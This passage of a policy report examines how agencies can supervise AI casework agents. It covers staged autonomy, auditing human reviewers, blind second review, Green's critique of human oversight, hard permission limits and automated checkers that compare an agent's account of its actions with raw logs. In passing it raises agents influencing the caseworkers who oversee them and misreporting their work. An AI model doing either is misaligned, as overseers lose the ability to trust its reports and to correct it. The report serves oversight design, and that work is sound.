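An agency can have experts approve everything at first, move to checking a sample once errors are rare enough, and return to approving everything if errors rise. Utah designed its prescription trials this way but has not yet published results from the later stages. The ICO's guidance suggests setting an acceptable error rate in advance and returning to manual review when automated decisions exceed it.

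The number of cases needed before each step depends on how rare the feared error is. If physicians checked 250 renewals in a drug class and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 renewals and find no dangerous ones.

Weak review can also make an agent look ready for more autonomy. If the agent is wrong on 2% of claims and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the office records an error rate of 1.2%. If the reviewers get tired and catch only 30%, the recorded rate falls to 0.6% and the agent seems to have improved. An agency should therefore base each increase in autonomy on the agent's error rate on cases that experts have decided without seeing its answer.

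An update can make an agent's earlier test results out of date. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article about AI, proposes that an agency give notice and update its documentation whenever a new version significantly changes outcomes, reasoning or the effects on particular groups. It would be sensible to also move the agent back a stage until the new version has passed the same tests. That would be slow with a supplier that updates often, but otherwise an untested version would have the freedom given to an older one on the basis of its test results.

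### Auditing the reviewers

Caputo recommends random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations. An official who approves drafts faster than anyone could read them isn't checking them. One who never overrides the system, or seems to do so at random, probably isn't using judgement. For the highest-stakes decisions, Caputo suggests that agencies require officials to write their own reasons instead of clicking "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add warning signs such as review times that stay the same when files become more complicated, or a reviewer who stops asking for more information.

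These measures are easy to collect because the software can record them automatically, but they are also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data for other purposes. The measures can also become unreliable once people have to meet them as targets (Goodhart's law).

For example, suppose a manager decides that a good reviewer overrides 5% of drafts. A caseworker reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are wrong. She corrects 12 of these and wrongly changes 5 good ones. That makes 17 overrides and leaves 13 wrong decisions. To reach 50 overrides, she needs 33 more. If she picks them at random, nearly all will have been correct, and she could end up with about 45 wrong decisions. She could also meet the target by rewording a sentence in each of 33 letters, which wouldn't affect any decisions. A minimum reading time is even easier to meet without doing the work, because she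 can leave the file open.

Blind second review, in which another expert decides the case again without seeing the earlier answers, is harder to game. Suppose a reviewer approves 950 of 1,000 drafts and overrides the other 50. The second expert decides all 50 overridden cases and a random 190 of the approved ones, or one in five. She agrees with 30 of the overrides and finds 3 wrong approvals, which suggests about 15 among all 950. The first reviewer therefore caught about 30 of 45 errors, a detection rate of 67%, and wrongly changed 20 of the 955 correct drafts, or about 2%.

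At 20 minutes a file, this takes 80 hours. The estimate is rough because it depends on just three wrong approvals. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, and an agency would need to combine results from several months or several reviewers to narrow that range. Experts also disagree, especially where the law leaves room for discretion, so someone has to settle the disputed cases.

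The second expert should preferably come from outside the unit. US airports also run covert tests in which people try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. GAO reports that when a contractor ran these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret.

### Who should run the checks

Planted errors and blind reviews have to continue for as long as the agent runs, but many agencies aren't organised to supervise continuously. In the six German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied, specialist units mostly stopped overseeing a system once they had approved it.

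Schmitz and colleagues would give daily supervision to the departments that do the work and have a central unit coordinate them. Some central control has to remain because an agent may influence the caseworkers who oversee it and because its work can cross several departments. Specialist units could also still test systems before launch and audit them occasionally.

The interviews partly support this. Officials who had worked in steering teams that brought compliance specialists into the project reported more success and fewer conflicts. But they said that oversight is well established only where the law requires it, and only one knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI in particular.

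Six interviews can reveal a problem but not how common it is. All six officials came from an AI course that the lead researcher coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The study also didn't compare agencies that spread oversight across departments with agencies that don't. Schmitz and colleagues say they found strong evidence that existing structures face severe challenges with agents, but six interviews can't support a claim that strong. The proposal is still sensible enough to try in one department.

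### Green's case against relying on human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that agencies should stop using human review as their main safeguard. Of the 41 policies it surveys from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, or require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

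Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, although judging a prediction is harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Second, the policies are meant to combine the consistency of rules with the flexibility of discretion, but they don't explain how to choose when the two conflict. Green's example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use risk scores in sentencing only if the scores didn't alter their decisions, a condition that makes the scores useless.

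The other flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable and shifts blame down to the operator. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. Green thinks the people who chose to use the software were more responsible than the detective. When the use of a system is itself unjust, even perfect review would not solve the problem, and it could make the system harder to challenge.

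Green proposes replacing human oversight with two-stage "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is appropriate. The explanation would cover whether this kind of use should be banned outright, how much discretion the decision requires, and whether tests show the algorithm to be accurate, fair and open to inspection. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can do so. It would test members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then the officials who will do the job. It would also have to plan to keep monitoring them.

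In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the plan. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. US federal agencies could use notice and comment, in which they publish a proposed rule and respond to public comments.

The proposal's strongest part is that it makes the agency prove its reviewers catch errors, which none of the main laws requires. It also addresses problems such as Ofqual's grading formula, which no individual reviewer could have fixed. But Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too broad. His evidence came from older tools that produced scores and recommendations, and professionals have since got good results working with such tools in the Colorado child protection trial and the Swedish breast screening trial. He also assumes that algorithms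 can't adapt to unusual circumstances, which is less true of agents.

Many agencies would struggle to carry out his plan. The IRS is missing impact assessments, and the Pentagon's office for responsible AI is understaffed. Organisations like these are unlikely to run good experiments on their own reviewers, and a small city would find it harder still. These agencies might produce a long report that nobody with the right expertise reads.

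The process could also take too long. Caputo warns that procedures pile up until government becomes slower and harder to understand. Changing a single number in a US air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. An agent could go through several versions in that time, while the existing service's mistakes would continue to affect people.

Caputo's own plan is lighter. An agency would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and changes, and could use it for many decisions. Courts would presume the technical side of a decision reasonable if the agency had audited the system to a set standard, but people could still challenge specific flaws. The auditors would come from the agency, from GAO and the inspectors general, and from a central body for the most important systems. This plan needs skilled auditors too, and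 no government has tested it. But it puts most of the effort where the stakes are high, so a system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a much more detailed file than one that sorts the post.

### Limits that don't depend on a reviewer

Software outside the agent can block an action no matter what the agent tries. The payment system can reject any transfer above a set amount, and the records system can restrict the agent to the file of the applicant whose claim it is handling. These limits work however fast the agent acts and aren't affected by fatigue. But they don't stop an agent from wrongly refusing a claim it has permission to decide.

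Someone also has to write good limits. In the study of permission policies, people who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved actions one by one. That figure comes from the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. An agency's security staff will probably write better rules than ordinary users, but they can't foresee everything either. Very tight limits also make more work for staff, who have to do whatever the agent can't.

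Automated monitoring uses other software to check the agent's work, for example by comparing its account of what it did with the raw logs. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different language models catch surprisingly different errors, so it helps to use more than one. Suppose two checkers each catch 60% of errors, wrongly flag 5% of correct drafts and make their mistakes independently. Among 1,000 drafts with 20 errors, they would together flag about 17 of the errors and 96 correct drafts. At 20 minutes per file, an expert would then spend about 38 hours reading 113 files instead of 333 hours reading all 1,000.

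Real checkers are unlikely to be fully independent, especially if they come from the same supplier. The study of planted errors also didn't measure false alarms. It used planted errors because pooling models doesn't show whether they all miss some kinds of error, and an agency could test its own checkers the same way. If the agency's instructions misstate the law, as in Robodebt, checkers that follow them will approve the wrong decisions that result.

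The last option is to not deploy the agent. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, an older tool that recommended cancer treatments, as an example of relying on reviewers to rescue a defective system. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge them. Not deploying also has a downside if the agent would have made fewer mistakes than the staff, or if the staff have a long backlog. An agency can often limit the agent to gathering documents while people make the decisions. It can also run the agent on real claims without using its answers until it knows how they compare with its caseworkers' answers.

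### Matching the supervision to the task

Green sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would leave decisions mainly to the algorithm when it is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, and to people alone when it is untrustworthy and much discretion is needed. In the remaining cases, he would have people decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. The table is also based on whether the agency can undo the action and how strong the evidence is.

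| Type of task | Supervision that the evidence supports | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine steps that are easy to correct, such as asking for a document | Fixed permissions and a random sample of finished work | Weak: mostly reasoning about costs, with no published results from agencies |
| Ordinary claims that the agent decides more accurately than staff | Automated checks and blind review of a sample, without approval of every draft | Moderate: Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often make a better AI's results worse, mainly with older tools |
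| Refusals, stopped payments and disclosures | A pause, with an expert who reads the documents before the draft | Mixed: forcing measures worked in some experiments and failed in others |
| Unusual cases and decisions that need discretion | An expert decides, and the agent gathers and summarises information | Moderate: Grimon and Mills found benefits from a score that left the decision to people |
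| Actions too fast for a person to follow | Limits outside the agent and automatic stops | Weak for casework: research on vehicles and robots shows that people need time to take over |
| Equal treatment of different groups | Statistical audits of drafts and final decisions, with experts checking the refusals | Strong that single reviewers miss such patterns; weaker on how well agencies correct them |
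| Work where the agent is untested or does worse than staff | No live use; a trial alongside caseworkers | Moderate: Amsterdam's trial of a score exposed faults before routine use |
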